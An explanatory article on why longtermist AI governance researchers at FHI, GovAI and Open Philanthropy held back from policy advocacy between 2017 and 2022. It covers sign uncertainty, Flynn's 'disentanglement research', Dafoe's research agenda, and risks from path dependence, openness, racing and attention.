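# Caution about policy action in early longtermist AI governance, 2017 to 2022, and why it gave way

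## The field in 2017 and the question of whether a policy would help or harm

Longtermist AI governance is the part of AI policy work whose practitioners care mainly about how advanced AI will affect the very long run. From about 2017 to 2022, many of them held back from recommending most policies. They thought that advanced AI could do extreme damage, up to human extinction, but that they could not tell whether a given law or treaty would reduce or increase the danger. So they put their money and time into research, training and new institutions, and did comparatively little advocacy, meaning attempts to persuade governments, companies or the public to adopt a particular policy. In 2023 leading holders of this view began to propose policies, and people in the field have argued since about whether the earlier restraint was prudent.

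### A small field with one large funder

People who held the view worked mainly at a research institute at Oxford and an American grantmaker. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's prospects, including existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential. FHI turned to AI gradually. According to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an insider's account (Sandberg 2024), its researchers came to think that a technical solution to AI safety might not be enough, because someone would still have to ensure that developers built and used the safe version. The political scientist Allan Dafoe joined in 2017 to set up a Governance of AI Program, which became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) a year later. GovAI left the university in 2021 to become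 an independent nonprofit, and FHI closed in April 2024.

The grantmaker was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. It began supporting work on AI risk in 2015 and soon became FHI's most important funder, with grants of £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Sandberg reports that the donation behind the 2018 grant was then the largest in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Open Philanthropy had also paid for Dafoe's work at Yale, where he ran a second research group that GovAI later absorbed.

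The researchers and the funder read each other's drafts and drew on the same budget, so their agreement that most policies were too uncertain to push did not come from two independent sources. However, Berger and Oehlsen, two of the funder's leaders, say in their retrospective *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that the funder gave grantees a good deal of freedom and knowingly supported people who disagreed with one another about the risks and the remedies.

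The field was tiny. GovAI counted five full-time researchers in its annual report for 2018. In 2020 Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's AI governance grantmaking, wrote *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*. It lists six grants for 2017, only three of which went almost wholly to AI governance, and seventeen for 2020. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), Muehlhauser guessed that a few thousand people in the world would call themselves primarily longtermist, and compared that with the roughly 700,000 registered Libertarian voters in the United States.

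### What they meant by transformative AI, and why the distant future counted

People in these circles used "AI governance" broadly. Muehlhauser used it to mean the norms, laws, processes, politics and institutions that affect what AI does to society, including those of companies as well as governments. In *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda for the new field, Dafoe distinguished safety research, which deals with how engineers build an AI system, from governance research, which deals with the institutions and circumstances in which people build and use it.

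Within that broad field, the group cared most about one kind of system. Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, called it "transformative AI" in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He briefly defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He also gave a longer definition, which a system could meet in any of three ways. It could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology of that importance. It could do the work that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or earned over half of the world's wages, at a cost similar to hiring people. Or it could itself be the technology that drives the change, as a very advanced form of surveillance or autonomous weaponry might be.

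Dafoe used the term more loosely, for AI that could radically change welfare, wealth or power. He argued that a looser definition lets researchers join the wider conversation about AI's effects and notice small developments that grow, although it may also distract them from the largest impacts. The relevant sense for the dispute over policy is the stricter one, AI that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did.

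Neither sense specifies how the system works. Muehlhauser wrote that nobody yet knew which designs or abilities would have such effects, and gave a deliberately mundane example in which fairly narrow software, placed inside American and Russian nuclear command, accidentally starts a war. This made rules hard to write, because legislators in 2017 could not yet identify the systems that would matter most.

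The field attended to something so remote because of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists reason that far more people may live in the future than live now, so an event that ends human history, or fixes it on a bad course, outweighs almost any gain or loss within one generation. Muehlhauser stated that Open Philanthropy's AI work belonged to the longtermist part of its portfolio. Dafoe used economics to connect this view to policy. He described the extreme risks as externalities, harms that fall on people other than those who cause them, and noted that these would affect later generations as well as other countries.

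Judging a policy by its distant effects changes which policies look important. Karnofsky, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a companion post of the same year, ranked AI misuse and accidents as his top concerns. He expected to give less attention to lost jobs and rising inequality, since those would probably develop gradually, leave time to respond, attract other people's efforts and fall short of a global catastrophe. Distant effects are also harder to assess. A rule on hiring software can visibly help applicants within a year or two, but their experience provides almost no evidence about whether the rule makes a catastrophe decades later more or less likely.

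### Sign uncertainty

Campaigners and funders pursue intermediate goals, which are more specific than "reduce extreme AI risk" but less specific than a particular project. One example is requiring a license to train the largest models. Supporters may fail to achieve such a goal because they lack the votes or because the technology to enforce it does not exist. They may also achieve it and find that it made the world worse.

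Sign uncertainty means not knowing whether achieving a goal would be good or bad overall, as distinct from not knowing whether anyone can achieve it. The name comes from arithmetic, because it is unclear whether the effect should have a plus or a minus sign in front of it.

Muehlhauser's main example, in the Open Philanthropy post of 2020, was tighter regulation of AI in the United States and Europe. If both pass strict rules and companies obey them, developers there may take more care, test for longer and release fewer dangerous systems, which would reduce the risk of catastrophe. But the rules may also slow those developers down while others carry on, so that a larger share of advanced AI comes from states which, in his words, "typically have lower safety standards and a less cooperative approach", and this may increase the risk. Even someone certain that the law will pass and work as drafted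 may not know which effect is larger. That depends on how easily development moves from one country to another, how far behind the rival states are, and how much danger the rules remove from the systems they reach.

His other example was the speed of AI progress in general. Faster progress might bring faster economic growth, which might make politics less zero-sum. But faster progress would also leave less time to develop and test the safeguards that transformative AI will need.

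Someone who doubts that a policy goal is attainable can hire better lobbyists, wait for a friendlier legislature, or accept low odds because success would be very valuable. None of this helps when it is unclear whether the policy would do good or harm. If the policy is harmful, a competent campaign for it does more harm than a clumsy one, while a failed campaign mostly wastes its budget. The possibility of real damage lowers the expected value of a grant, and Muehlhauser reported that it often did so by enough to take a goal off Open Philanthropy's list of priorities. He met this problem more often in AI governance than in grants for technical alignment research, though he did not think those grants were free of it.

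Karnofsky had already raised this worry in 2016, when he wrote that government regulation of AI at that time would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive, partly because it might drive research underground or abroad. He leaned towards thinking that regulation then would do harm on balance, while Muehlhauser, four years later, left open whether tighter regulation would help or harm.

A bare possibility of harm is not enough reason to stop a policy, since every large policy has some remote effects of unknown sign and governments legislate anyway. Those who held the cautious view thought this field was different because its disagreements were about more basic questions. By 2021, Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible intermediate goals with other experienced people in longtermist AI governance. He found very little consensus on which goals would do more good than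 harm, and no agreement on whether existential risk is lower when AI progress is faster or slower. Many AI policies alter the pace of development, whatever else they do, so a person who does not know which pace is safer cannot tell whether those policies would help or harm.

### The setting, and how long people thought they had

In 2017 the public had no general-purpose chatbot to try. The transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, appeared that year, and OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until 2022. No product resembled a superhuman AI system, so an official who wanted to understand the risk of one had to rely on books and papers.

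Governments were paying attention to AI, mostly as a matter of industry and defence. China had made it a top-level strategic priority, and France had a national strategy. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, listed the French plan, the United States' defence authorisation act for 2019 and Google's AI principles as background to a podcast interview with Dafoe. Extreme risk received less attention. Muehlhauser observed in 2020 that relatively few people in AI governance shared his focus on transformative AI. He found this understandable, because the subject was speculative, lay beyond most institutions' planning horizon, and might allow no useful work until later. Sandberg recalls that the outside world long regarded the governance of transformative AI as an eccentric pursuit. Dafoe, however, said in 2018 that leaders of governments and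 companies were already asking for policy guidance, and that scholars had almost none to give. These accounts are compatible if the leaders wanted advice on AI in general.

Estimates put transformative AI decades away. In May 2016, Karnofsky gave the estimate that shaped Open Philanthropy's plans, a chance of at least 10% that transformative AI would arrive by 2036. He said he was moderately confident in that figure and highly confident only that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 1% or more. He based the estimate largely on undocumented conversations, many of them with three young AI researchers who were his friends, and conceded that he could not expect to convince outsiders. He also thought it quite plausible that the technology was more than a century away.

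Dafoe's agenda gave similar numbers. He cited a survey in which AI researchers gave a chance of about 10% within a decade, and about 25% within two, that AI would surpass people at every task, but he warned that the respondents had no proven skill at forecasting. About five years after the first estimate, Karnofsky gave his own odds on his blog Cold Takes as over 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

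These horizons look long in hindsight, but they struck people as short at the time. Berger and Oehlsen remember that the 2016 figure "felt very bold", and Open Philanthropy described the view behind it as very contentious. Karnofsky argued that philanthropists should treat twenty years as urgent, because fields and institutions grow slowly and someone has to start early. Yet the same estimate left a 90% chance, or somewhat less, that transformative AI would not arrive before 2036, so spending a few years on study before asking for laws did not look reckless. In a 2017 essay, Carrick Flynn, a member of the Oxford programme, argued for putting understanding first.

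### Whose caution it was

One circle, a minority within AI policy, held this stance. Throughout the same years, campaigners against autonomous weapons sought international restrictions on them, and researchers and activists in AI ethics pressed for rules on systems already in use. Most of them did not judge a policy by how it might change the odds of extinction, so it seemed much clearer to them whether their proposals would help or harm.

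The cautious circle still took part in policy discussions. GovAI's *About us* listed advising decision makers among its tasks, and in 2018 Dafoe spoke at a hearing of the European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence. That year FHI also helped to produce a widely reported study of malicious uses of AI, which included proposals for preventing them. But these researchers mostly declined to pick a law or a treaty and work for its adoption.

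Uncertainty about whether a policy would help or harm is not by itself a reason to wait. A legislature could pass the policy, watch what happens, and repeal it if the results are bad. The case for waiting therefore depends largely on whether early mistakes can be reversed. People who feared path dependence, the tendency of early choices to make later alternatives harder to adopt, had a reason to hold back that people with more faith in amendment and repeal did not share.

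The harm from delay depends mostly on how soon transformative AI arrives. Five years of study do little harm if it is forty years away, but if it is ten years away, they use up half the time for passing laws and learning to enforce them, while the companies to be regulated grow richer and better connected.

Waiting also has to be useful, which it is if research can establish whether the main policies would help or harm, or at least reduce the uncertainty. If the answer depends on facts that will emerge only when the technology is close, a decade of careful research may make the decision little easier.

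Whether early advocacy helps or harms also depends on what others would do. If nobody else would act, pushing for a law too early may start the process in a bad direction, while restraint keeps options open. If governments, companies and other campaigners are going to write the rules anyway, restraint does not preserve those options, and it leaves the people who have thought most about extreme risks out of the drafting.

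## The view that understanding had to come first

Carrick Flynn argued for research before policy in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, posted to the Effective Altruism Forum on 27 September 2017. Effective altruists try to work out how they can do the most good, and some of them wanted to go into AI policy. Flynn told his readers that most of them, even the extremely talented, would find it hard to contribute directly in the near term, because nobody yet knew which policies to work for. He wrote in a personal capacity, but he had been FHI's main recruiter for over a year and managed its AI strategy programme. He later became founding assistant director of GovAI (Brookings, *Carrick Flynn*).

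### The order in which the work had to happen

Flynn distinguished AI strategy research from policy implementation. Strategy research is the study of how humanity can best get through the transition to a world with advanced AI. Implementation is everything people normally do to advance a policy in government, companies or nonprofits, such as lobbying, communications and allocating funds. He thought implementation had mostly stalled because strategy research had not got far enough.

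Strategy research was slow because its questions depended on one another. His list included how the technology will develop, whether one actor or several will end up with the most advanced systems, how open researchers should be, and how rival states might come to trust each other. For example, whether AI companies should publish their methods depends on how close the competition between them is, which depends on how fast methods spread, which depends on how much the companies publish. These questions also lay outside the established disciplines, so nobody could simply hand one to an economist or a lawyer.

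Flynn expected progress to come in a fixed order. First, a few people with an unusual talent would work out what the questions were. This would produce narrower questions that experts in Chinese politics, international relations, forecasting, economics and law could study with methods they already had. Their findings would yield a strategic direction and then concrete recommendations, and only after that could large numbers of people usefully work to get policies adopted. He compared these people to the framers of a house, who cannot start until the foundation is finished.

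Flynn thought that one piece of good conceptual work could create jobs for dozens or hundreds of other researchers and implementers. If he was right that understanding had to come before policy action, even a small early advance would be very valuable, while an extra lobbyist would have nothing reliable to lobby for.

His evidence supported only part of this sequence, the step from conceptual work to narrower questions. He pointed out that answerable research questions had already emerged as Nick Bostrom and others sketched the considerations around advanced AI. He gave no example of narrower questions leading to policy recommendations, though he strongly believed that the recommendations should follow.

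Jade Leung commented on a draft that the scheme left out policy research, the study of which mechanisms could best carry out a strategy before anyone negotiates or lobbies for them. Flynn printed her comment in an endnote and agreed that the gap was important. The gap matters to his argument because some policy research can be done before the strategy is settled. For example, engineers and lawyers can work out how inspectors would check compliance with an AI treaty before anyone has decided whether the treaty is a good idea.

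In the meantime, Flynn advised readers to prepare, because he thought the period in which action would count might be very short and might require a massive and sophisticated effort. He wanted them to get degrees and experience, stay in touch with one another, and above all find positions of influence, especially in the United States federal government. This was field-building, which means developing the people, institutions and networks that a field needs without committing them to a particular policy. He saw a shortage here too, since FHI alone had to fill four management and administrative posts within a few months. One of his reviewers added that the two shortages were connected, because the field badly needed new institutions, but researchers had to answer more of the basic questions before anyone could know which ones to build.

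People who wanted research first also wanted it done quickly, so that policy could follow sooner. They did not assume that they had plenty of time. In a talk at a 2017 effective altruism conference, Dafoe called for urgent research on "AI grand strategy" and said that designing and enacting global policy would take much further work. *Governing the AI Revolution*, the notice for a talk he gave at CISAC, a Stanford security centre, describes the deadline for solutions as unknown "but plausibly impending".

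### Disentanglement research

Flynn called the conceptual work at the start of the sequence disentanglement research. He meant work on ideas and questions in an area where the core concepts, questions and methods are still under-defined, so that others can then study them. In the version he posted to LessWrong, another discussion forum, he compared it to untangling knots in an enormous ball of fuzz. He said he had made up the term for that one post, but it stayed in use, and the EA Forum now has an encyclopedia-style entry titled *Disentanglement research*.

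Flynn saw Bostrom as the model of someone good at this work. Flynn had tried it himself and failed, and had watched cleverer people struggle. He thought the ability was rare and not reliably linked to other talents, and the only good sign of it he knew was having already done such work well. He advised beginners to read around, find a topic and "do magic". This was a weakness in the plan, because everything else depended on a skill that its leading recruiter did not know how to find or teach.

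Leung, who commented on drafts, made the idea more concrete by suggesting what a useful product might look like. It could be a conceptual model of one part of AI strategy, setting out its components, the relevant variables inside and outside it, and the links between them. It could also be an analysis of the pressures on a few actors, or a possible future broken down into non-overlapping hypotheses that together cover every case.

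Ben Garfinkel suggested that one question that seemed to need disentangling was how AI could plausibly develop and how the policy implications of each path would differ. AI might improve steadily and piecemeal, as technology did during the Industrial Revolution, or it might jump from roughly the systems of 2017 to systems more capable than people at nearly everything. Garfinkel thought the real course would probably resemble neither extreme. Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Eric Drexler, three writers on the future of AI, had each emphasised a different picture, but they had trouble explaining their views to one another, partly because terms such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) were vague. Garfinkel wanted scenarios classified clearly enough for people to say that a policy would help in scenarios A and B but not in C, and he thought AI strategy had not yet reached that point.

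One example is strict liability for AI accidents, which makes a developer pay for the damage its system causes even if the developer took reasonable care. The scenarios and scores below are invented. A positive score means the policy lowers the risk of catastrophe, and a negative score means it raises that risk.

| Scenario | What happens under strict liability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A. AI improves gradually, and most countries pass similar laws | Early accidents are small. Courts award damages, insurers charge careless developers more, and developers take more care. | +2 |
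| B. AI improves in a sudden jump | The first serious accident costs far more than any company could pay, so the threat of damages changes little. | 0 |
| C. AI improves gradually, but one country passes the law alone | Developers move to places with weaker laws and take fewer precautions there. | −3 |

Suppose A has a probability of 50%, B 20% and C 30%. The expected effect of the law is then 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 − 0.3 × 3 = +0.1, so it is barely worth supporting. If A and C each have a probability of 40% instead, the expected effect is 0.4 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.4, so the law would be expected to do harm. Two sensible people could easily differ by ten percentage points on these probabilities.

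The table splits the unmanageable question of whether to support the law into smaller ones: how readily companies move abroad when their liability rises, and how large an accident a company can pay for before it goes bankrupt. Lawyers and economists can look for evidence on both in other industries. The table cannot settle the larger question, but it also suggests a better policy. A campaigner worried about scenario C could press several countries to pass the law together.

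With these numbers, doing the research first is far better than acting at once. Someone who supports the law now can expect a gain of 0.1. Someone who first learns which scenario is coming can support the law in A and leave it alone in C, for an expected gain of 0.5 × 2 = 1.0, ten times as much. Doing the research first would still be better if the delay halved the law's benefit.

This result assumes that research can tell the scenarios apart in advance and that a bad law does lasting harm. If legislators in scenario C quickly repealed the law, reducing the loss to 0.5, acting now would be worth 1.0 − 0.15 = 0.85. Waiting would then be worse if the delay reduced the benefit by more than 15%.

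### Undecided policies and the few exceptions

Flynn named five policy questions on which he thought the right answer was still unclear:

- whether intellectual property law for machine learning should be tighter or looser
- whether there should be a national AI lab
- whether the government should spend more on AI research
- how to regulate lethal autonomous weapons
- whether developers should be strictly liable for AI accidents

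Most of these concern the pace of AI development, over which the field was divided, or who controls the technology. Flynn wanted people to wait until the strategic picture was clear and then push for whatever would lead to the best outcome. He argued against guessing in the meantime because laws are hard to reverse soon after someone has lobbied for them and arms races are easier to start than to stop.

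People usually handle uncertainty about policy with rules of thumb, such as that competition is healthy or that governments should not spy on their citizens. Flynn thought these rules might fail for AI. He had heard thoughtful people give at least minimally plausible arguments that openness, antitrust law, government regulation, campaigning against autonomous weapons and drawing wide attention to the problems of AI might be bad. He had heard similar arguments that invasive surveillance, greater corporate concentration and weaker cybersecurity might be good. He found these arguments very counterintuitive, and stressed that the people making them were exploring possibilities and did not hold these positions strongly.

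That is fairly weak evidence against the rules of thumb, since a clever person can make a minimally plausible case against almost any policy. Flynn did not reproduce the arguments, but Dafoe's agenda gives serious reasons for at least two of the items. Dafoe expected better surveillance technology to first shift power towards authoritarian governments, but he noted that it could also let states check whether others were keeping an AI agreement. On openness, he reasoned that if a race is likely, and if close races are more dangerous than races with a clear leader, leading developers should arguably keep their capabilities from spreading. In both cases a familiar rule gives a clear answer, but the longtermist's answer depends on facts that nobody had established.

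Flynn made some exceptions for actions he regarded as robustly good, meaning that they could be expected to help in most plausible scenarios. He thought governments could already fund safety research, commit to a common good principle (roughly, that advanced AI should benefit everyone) and avoid arms races. More tentatively, he added joint research projects between governments, which would be located in relatively neutral countries, open to any member and strongly committed to the common good. One reviewer warned him that this part of the essay might be controversial.

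The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had doubts about the joint projects. He agreed that arms races were probably bad, but saw many ways to avoid or soften them and did not yet see good grounds for choosing between these options. A large new project might create more opportunities for leaks and make the subject too political. Governments could instead give money and hardware to existing developers that allowed inspections, though this would also have advantages and drawbacks. He concluded that detailed proposals were unlikely to be robust while there were so many gaps in knowledge about both strategy and the facts.

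Brundage's comment points to a difficulty with the whole list. "Avoid an arms race" is easy to agree with because it names an aim without a means, and proposing a means brings back the uncertainty about whether it would help or harm. Funding safety research is the only one of the four items that a legislature could have acted on without first settling another strategic question. Even on funding, Flynn was selective, counting safety research as a safe bet but leaving government funding for AI research in general undecided.

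### How far others agreed

Flynn reported "a wide consensus in the community" that, apart from a few robust recommendations, it was important not to act or propose concrete policies prematurely. He did not cite a survey, but he had spent a year recruiting for FHI and was well placed to know what people in his own circle thought. He thanked twelve people for comments on his drafts, including Dafoe, Karnofsky and Muehlhauser, but warned that none of them should be taken to endorse the essay. His report is good evidence about the Oxford group and its funder, but much weaker evidence about AI policy experts elsewhere. Even on the forum, some readers argued against it in the comments.

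In the endnotes, some of Flynn's reviewers questioned how important or central disentanglement research was. According to Flynn, the main disagreement was over how many well-defined questions remained unanswered, how much answering them would clarify, and whether it was better to work on those or to produce new ones. If many such questions were already available, ordinary specialists could start at once, and the field depended less on a handful of people like Bostrom. Another commenter did not think Flynn had picked a good sample of important questions. These disputes were about what to study, and no endnote records a reviewer who thought it was time to campaign.

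The essay is now labelled "No longer endorsed" on the Effective Altruism Forum, with no explanation. Flynn may have changed his mind about waiting, or he may have withdrawn career advice that had gone out of date, such as the notices of vacancies at FHI in 2017. He wrote in the original text that he would not be surprised if his views changed. We can therefore infer little about the argument from the label, and the essay is still good evidence of what people in this circle thought when he wrote it.

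### Dafoe's agenda and the research around it

Flynn had told his readers to expect a broad research agenda from FHI. Dafoe drafted it in July 2017 and published it in August 2018. While still working on it, he said in *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, a podcast episode from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, that almost a dozen people were studying aspects of the governance problem. GovAI listed the agenda first in its summary of the year's research.

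Dafoe divided the field into three clusters and compared the work to building a new city. Research on the technical landscape covers what AI can do and what limits it, much as a builder needs to know the price and strength of steel. AI politics covers the motives of companies, governments and publics, who correspond to the city's developers, businesses and residents. Work on ideal governance draws up the master plan by asking which institutions people would create if they could cooperate. The draft that Flynn quoted in 2017 had a fourth cluster, AI policy, for crafting the actual policies for building the city. The published agenda has no such cluster, although Dafoe encouraged researchers to favour questions that bear directly on urgent policy decisions.

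The agenda consists mainly of questions, which Dafoe put in a deliberate order. He began with whether AI will advance rapidly across many abilities at once, because if it does, there is little point in studying which abilities will arrive first. He then listed ways this could happen. One general ability might underlie many tasks, AI systems might start to speed up AI research, or there might be a "hardware overhang", a large stock of computers that suddenly becomes far more useful when someone finds a better algorithm. He also gave a reason to doubt such an advance, which is that technological progress tends to be gradual and uneven. Garfinkel's question about scenarios had thus become several smaller ones, each with arguments on both sides.

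The agenda's clearest piece of disentangling is a scale for how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe. If the problem is easy, preventing catastrophe adds perhaps 1 to 10% to the cost of developing a system. If it is of medium difficulty, safety adds 10 to 100%. If it is hard, safety costs more than the system itself, and Dafoe compared the task to landing on the moon without a single test launch. He also allowed that we may not know how hard the problem is.

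Within the medium range, Dafoe separated four views about what companies will do. They may already have good reason to build safely, as bridge builders do. They may gain that reason after a few accidents lead to lawsuits and regulation. Their incentives may never be quite right, but humanity may muddle through, as it has with nuclear weapons. Or the pursuit of profit and power, together with overconfidence, may defeat efforts to build safely. People who disagree about regulating AI often hold different views on this scale without saying so. Someone who expects small accidents to teach companies caution can reasonably oppose early regulation, but that reasoning doesn't work for someone who expects the first serious accident to be irreversible. The person who posted Dafoe's agenda to an online forum singled out the scale as a good way to make the difficulty of the problem precise.

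Dafoe connected the scale to policy. If making AI safe reduces its performance only slightly, and small gains in performance bring little extra money or power, then ordinary institutions can probably cope. If the trade-off is steep and the rewards for being ahead are large, the world may need more extreme measures. He thought these conditions could affect the value of arrangements such as protection for whistleblowers, a place for AI scientists in decision making, and technical checks on the properties of AI systems. This comes close to the conditional statements Garfinkel had asked for. But a judgement about which condition held was still missing, and without one a government could not tell which measures to adopt.

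Dafoe said he had deliberately not ranked the questions. He believed there was a vast range of work to do and that people should specialise according to their skills and interests. His simplest rule of thumb was to begin with whatever questions "most grab you". That is sensible advice for founding an academic field, where it helps to have people exploring in many directions. It suits Flynn's plan less well, because people who need particular answers before they can act have a reason to work on those first.

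Some researchers did take up narrower questions. Dafoe recommended Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, an FHI report of March 2018, for its overview of China's AI strategy and capabilities, a subject on which Flynn had asked for specialists. Garfinkel reviewed recent developments in cryptography and what they might mean for political and economic institutions. Cryptography bears on the problem of surveillance because certain kinds of encryption let an investigator search data for signs of wrongdoing without being able to read the rest. If they work well enough, states might be able to monitor an agreement without giving up as much privacy. The broad question of whether more surveillance would be good or bad thus led to a technical one that a single researcher could usefully study. Answering it would not be enough to set a policy, since someone would still have to decide what the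 agreement should forbid.

Newcomers were still getting similar advice four years after Flynn's essay. *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, a careers guide posted to the Effective Altruism Forum in November 2021, recommends spending the first few years learning the issues, doing research and meeting people in the field "rather than pushing for a specific proposal". It also repeats that the field's key questions are not clearly formulated and that the field needs disentanglement research.

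## How early action was expected to do harm

People who held back from advocacy believed that a premature campaign could leave the world worse off than no campaign. Flynn gave his reasons in a few sentences and endnotes. Bostrom and others developed some of them further, and together they described six ways early action could backfire.

The evidence for the six expected harms is uneven. The fear that warnings will start a race between states has a precedent in the atomic bomb. The unilateralist's curse, by which the most optimistic member of a group decides for everyone, follows from a simple mathematical model, and there are historical examples for and against it. For path dependence, unwanted attention, politicisation and displacement, people in the field offered mainly analogies and plausible reasoning.

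### Path dependence

Once a law is in force, it gains defenders. Officials build careers on enforcing it, companies that have paid to comply want their rivals to bear the same cost, and legislators who voted for it are slow to admit a mistake. Campaigners who had asked for the law would have less credibility when they asked for it to be reversed. Flynn made this point in one sentence of *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* and gave no examples.

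The lack of evidence about distant effects makes this worse. Daniel Dewey, then a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, told an effective altruism audience in *Potential risks from advanced AI* that nobody can run several experiments on the long-term course of civilisation. A harmful law might stand for years before anyone had evidence against it, and by then it would have defenders.

A reader commenting on Flynn's essay argued that waiting also has lasting effects. While careful people hold back, others who care less about rigour or welfare get their favoured policies adopted, and those who advise governments early tend to have more influence later. The reader noted that China had published a national AI strategy a few months earlier and that think tanks in Washington were starting AI programmes. The reader accepted that early choices last, and concluded that the right people should make them.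 Neither side offered evidence on how often legislatures correct early technology laws, although the argument depends on it.

### A policy that could help at first and harm later

Path dependence does the most damage when a policy works well at first and badly later, because the early success entrenches it. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) analysed a possible example, the practice of publishing AI research and code freely.

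He thought openness was probably good in the short run. Letting one more person use a piece of software costs almost nothing, so free release spreads useful techniques through the economy. The gain would be modest, since the leading companies at the time already published much of their work.

The long-run effect of openness could be the opposite. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, and the race to build the most advanced systems becomes closer. Bostrom imagined a system that works but needs six more months to make it safe. A developer with a year's lead could finish that work before its rivals caught up, but one with a two-month lead could finish it only by letting a less careful rival go first. A narrow lead is also a problem if the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. Openness also puts more teams near the front,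 which makes it more likely that at least one would go ahead without adequate safeguards.

Some long-run effects favor openness. Outside experts can examine an open project, and Bostrom suspected that developers deceive themselves more easily about safety than about performance, which is easier to test objectively. Openness also makes it less likely that one small group will keep the benefits of advanced AI to itself. Whether openness is desirable overall depends partly on how much weight future generations receive. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, which gives anyone who prioritizes people now alive a strong reason to want the benefits sooner. If future generations count equally, a small change in the risk of extinction matters more.

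Developers could be open now and secretive near the end, since today's algorithms will have spread by then anyway, but Bostrom saw two problems with this compromise. First, a norm of openness may take root, or developers may make promises that they cannot easily withdraw. Second, if they can withdraw the promises, these lose much of their value, because a rival has less reason to rush only if it believes that it will share in the benefits even if it loses the race. The lock-in that makes a mistaken policy more harmful therefore also makes a good commitment credible. *Thoughts on the weapon of openness* adds that organisations can work well in secret during a short emergency but grow less effective and more corrupt if the secrecy lasts.

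Bostrom called his conclusions tentative. He was much more confident that developers should share safety techniques, and he generally favoured openness about their goals. A campaign for "openness" could therefore do good or harm, depending on what campaigners asked developers to publish.

### Racing

A warning that advanced AI could be extremely dangerous also implies that it could be extremely powerful. An official who hears it may decide that the priority is to get the technology before a rival does. The official's government then funds a programme, the rival notices and funds its own, and both become less willing to wait for testing.

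Something like this happened with nuclear weapons. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. He first vowed to tell nobody, according to *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). When war broke out, he decided that German scientists were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), a draft paper published by GovAI, says that fear of a German bomb also contributed to the American decision to build one. The case shows that an exaggerated fear of a rival can start a dangerous programme. It is less direct evidence about safety campaigns, since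 Rotblat told his colleagues so that Britain would have a bomb.

For AI, the main paper from the period was *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), by the Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh. They distinguished the risks of an actual race from the risks of talking about one. Either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. They also looked for ways to encourage collaboration by describing the rush to build powerful AI differently.

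A formal model in GovAI's *Safety Not Guaranteed* suggests that race talk would be most harmful between near-equals whose hostility it increases. In the model, a leading state and a laggard must decide whether to deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the two are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard does not deploy the risky technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is close behind, the laggard gambles for an advantage by deploying the technology before learning how to make it safe.

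However, governments already knew that AI was powerful without longtermists telling them. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that the leader in AI would rule the world, and *Killer Apps* (2019), published by the Washington defence think tank CNAS, counted more than a dozen national AI initiatives. Companies had their own reasons to talk about a race. Mark Zuckerberg warned the US Senate in 2018 that restrictions on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors pull ahead, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer. The article also repeats a New Yorker report that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money. One official later decided that Altman had been making a sales pitch.

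Even so, longtermist ideas seem to have contributed. The United States restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, and Transformer traces part of the preparatory work to Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at FHI. After ChatGPT appeared, several ideas spread among American policymakers, including "decisive strategic advantage", the idea that whoever builds the most advanced AI first will dominate everyone else. Bostrom coined that phrase in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as *Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* criticizes people who hear futurists discuss an AI race and repeat the phrase without examining the assumptions behind it.

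This is suggestive evidence for the racing mechanism, but the Transformer article relies on a forthcoming paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it is not an independent check on his earlier warning. The evidence also fits the cautious view awkwardly. Matheny worked inside government institutions, and two of the organisations that shaped official thinking, according to the article, were the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and RAND, which both had Open Philanthropy funding. Their ideas reached officials through research posts and government jobs, the kind of field-building that advocates of caution preferred to public campaigns.

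It is also unclear whether the result was bad. If close races are the most dangerous, as Bostrom argued, a policy that widens the gap might give the leader time for safety work. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) records that specialists still disagreed about whether the race itself was the greatest danger. Meanwhile, *Yellow Techno-Peril* describes talk of a race as increasingly prominent despite the warnings, and in 2025 the Trump administration called its AI plan "Winning the AI Race".

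### Attention

A public warning also reaches entrepreneurs, investors, armed forces and criminals. To convince people that a capability is dangerous, a campaigner has to describe what it could do, and some listeners will want it. They may then hire researchers and speed up its development. Flynn listed such attention hazards among the questions that needed study, but did not elaborate.

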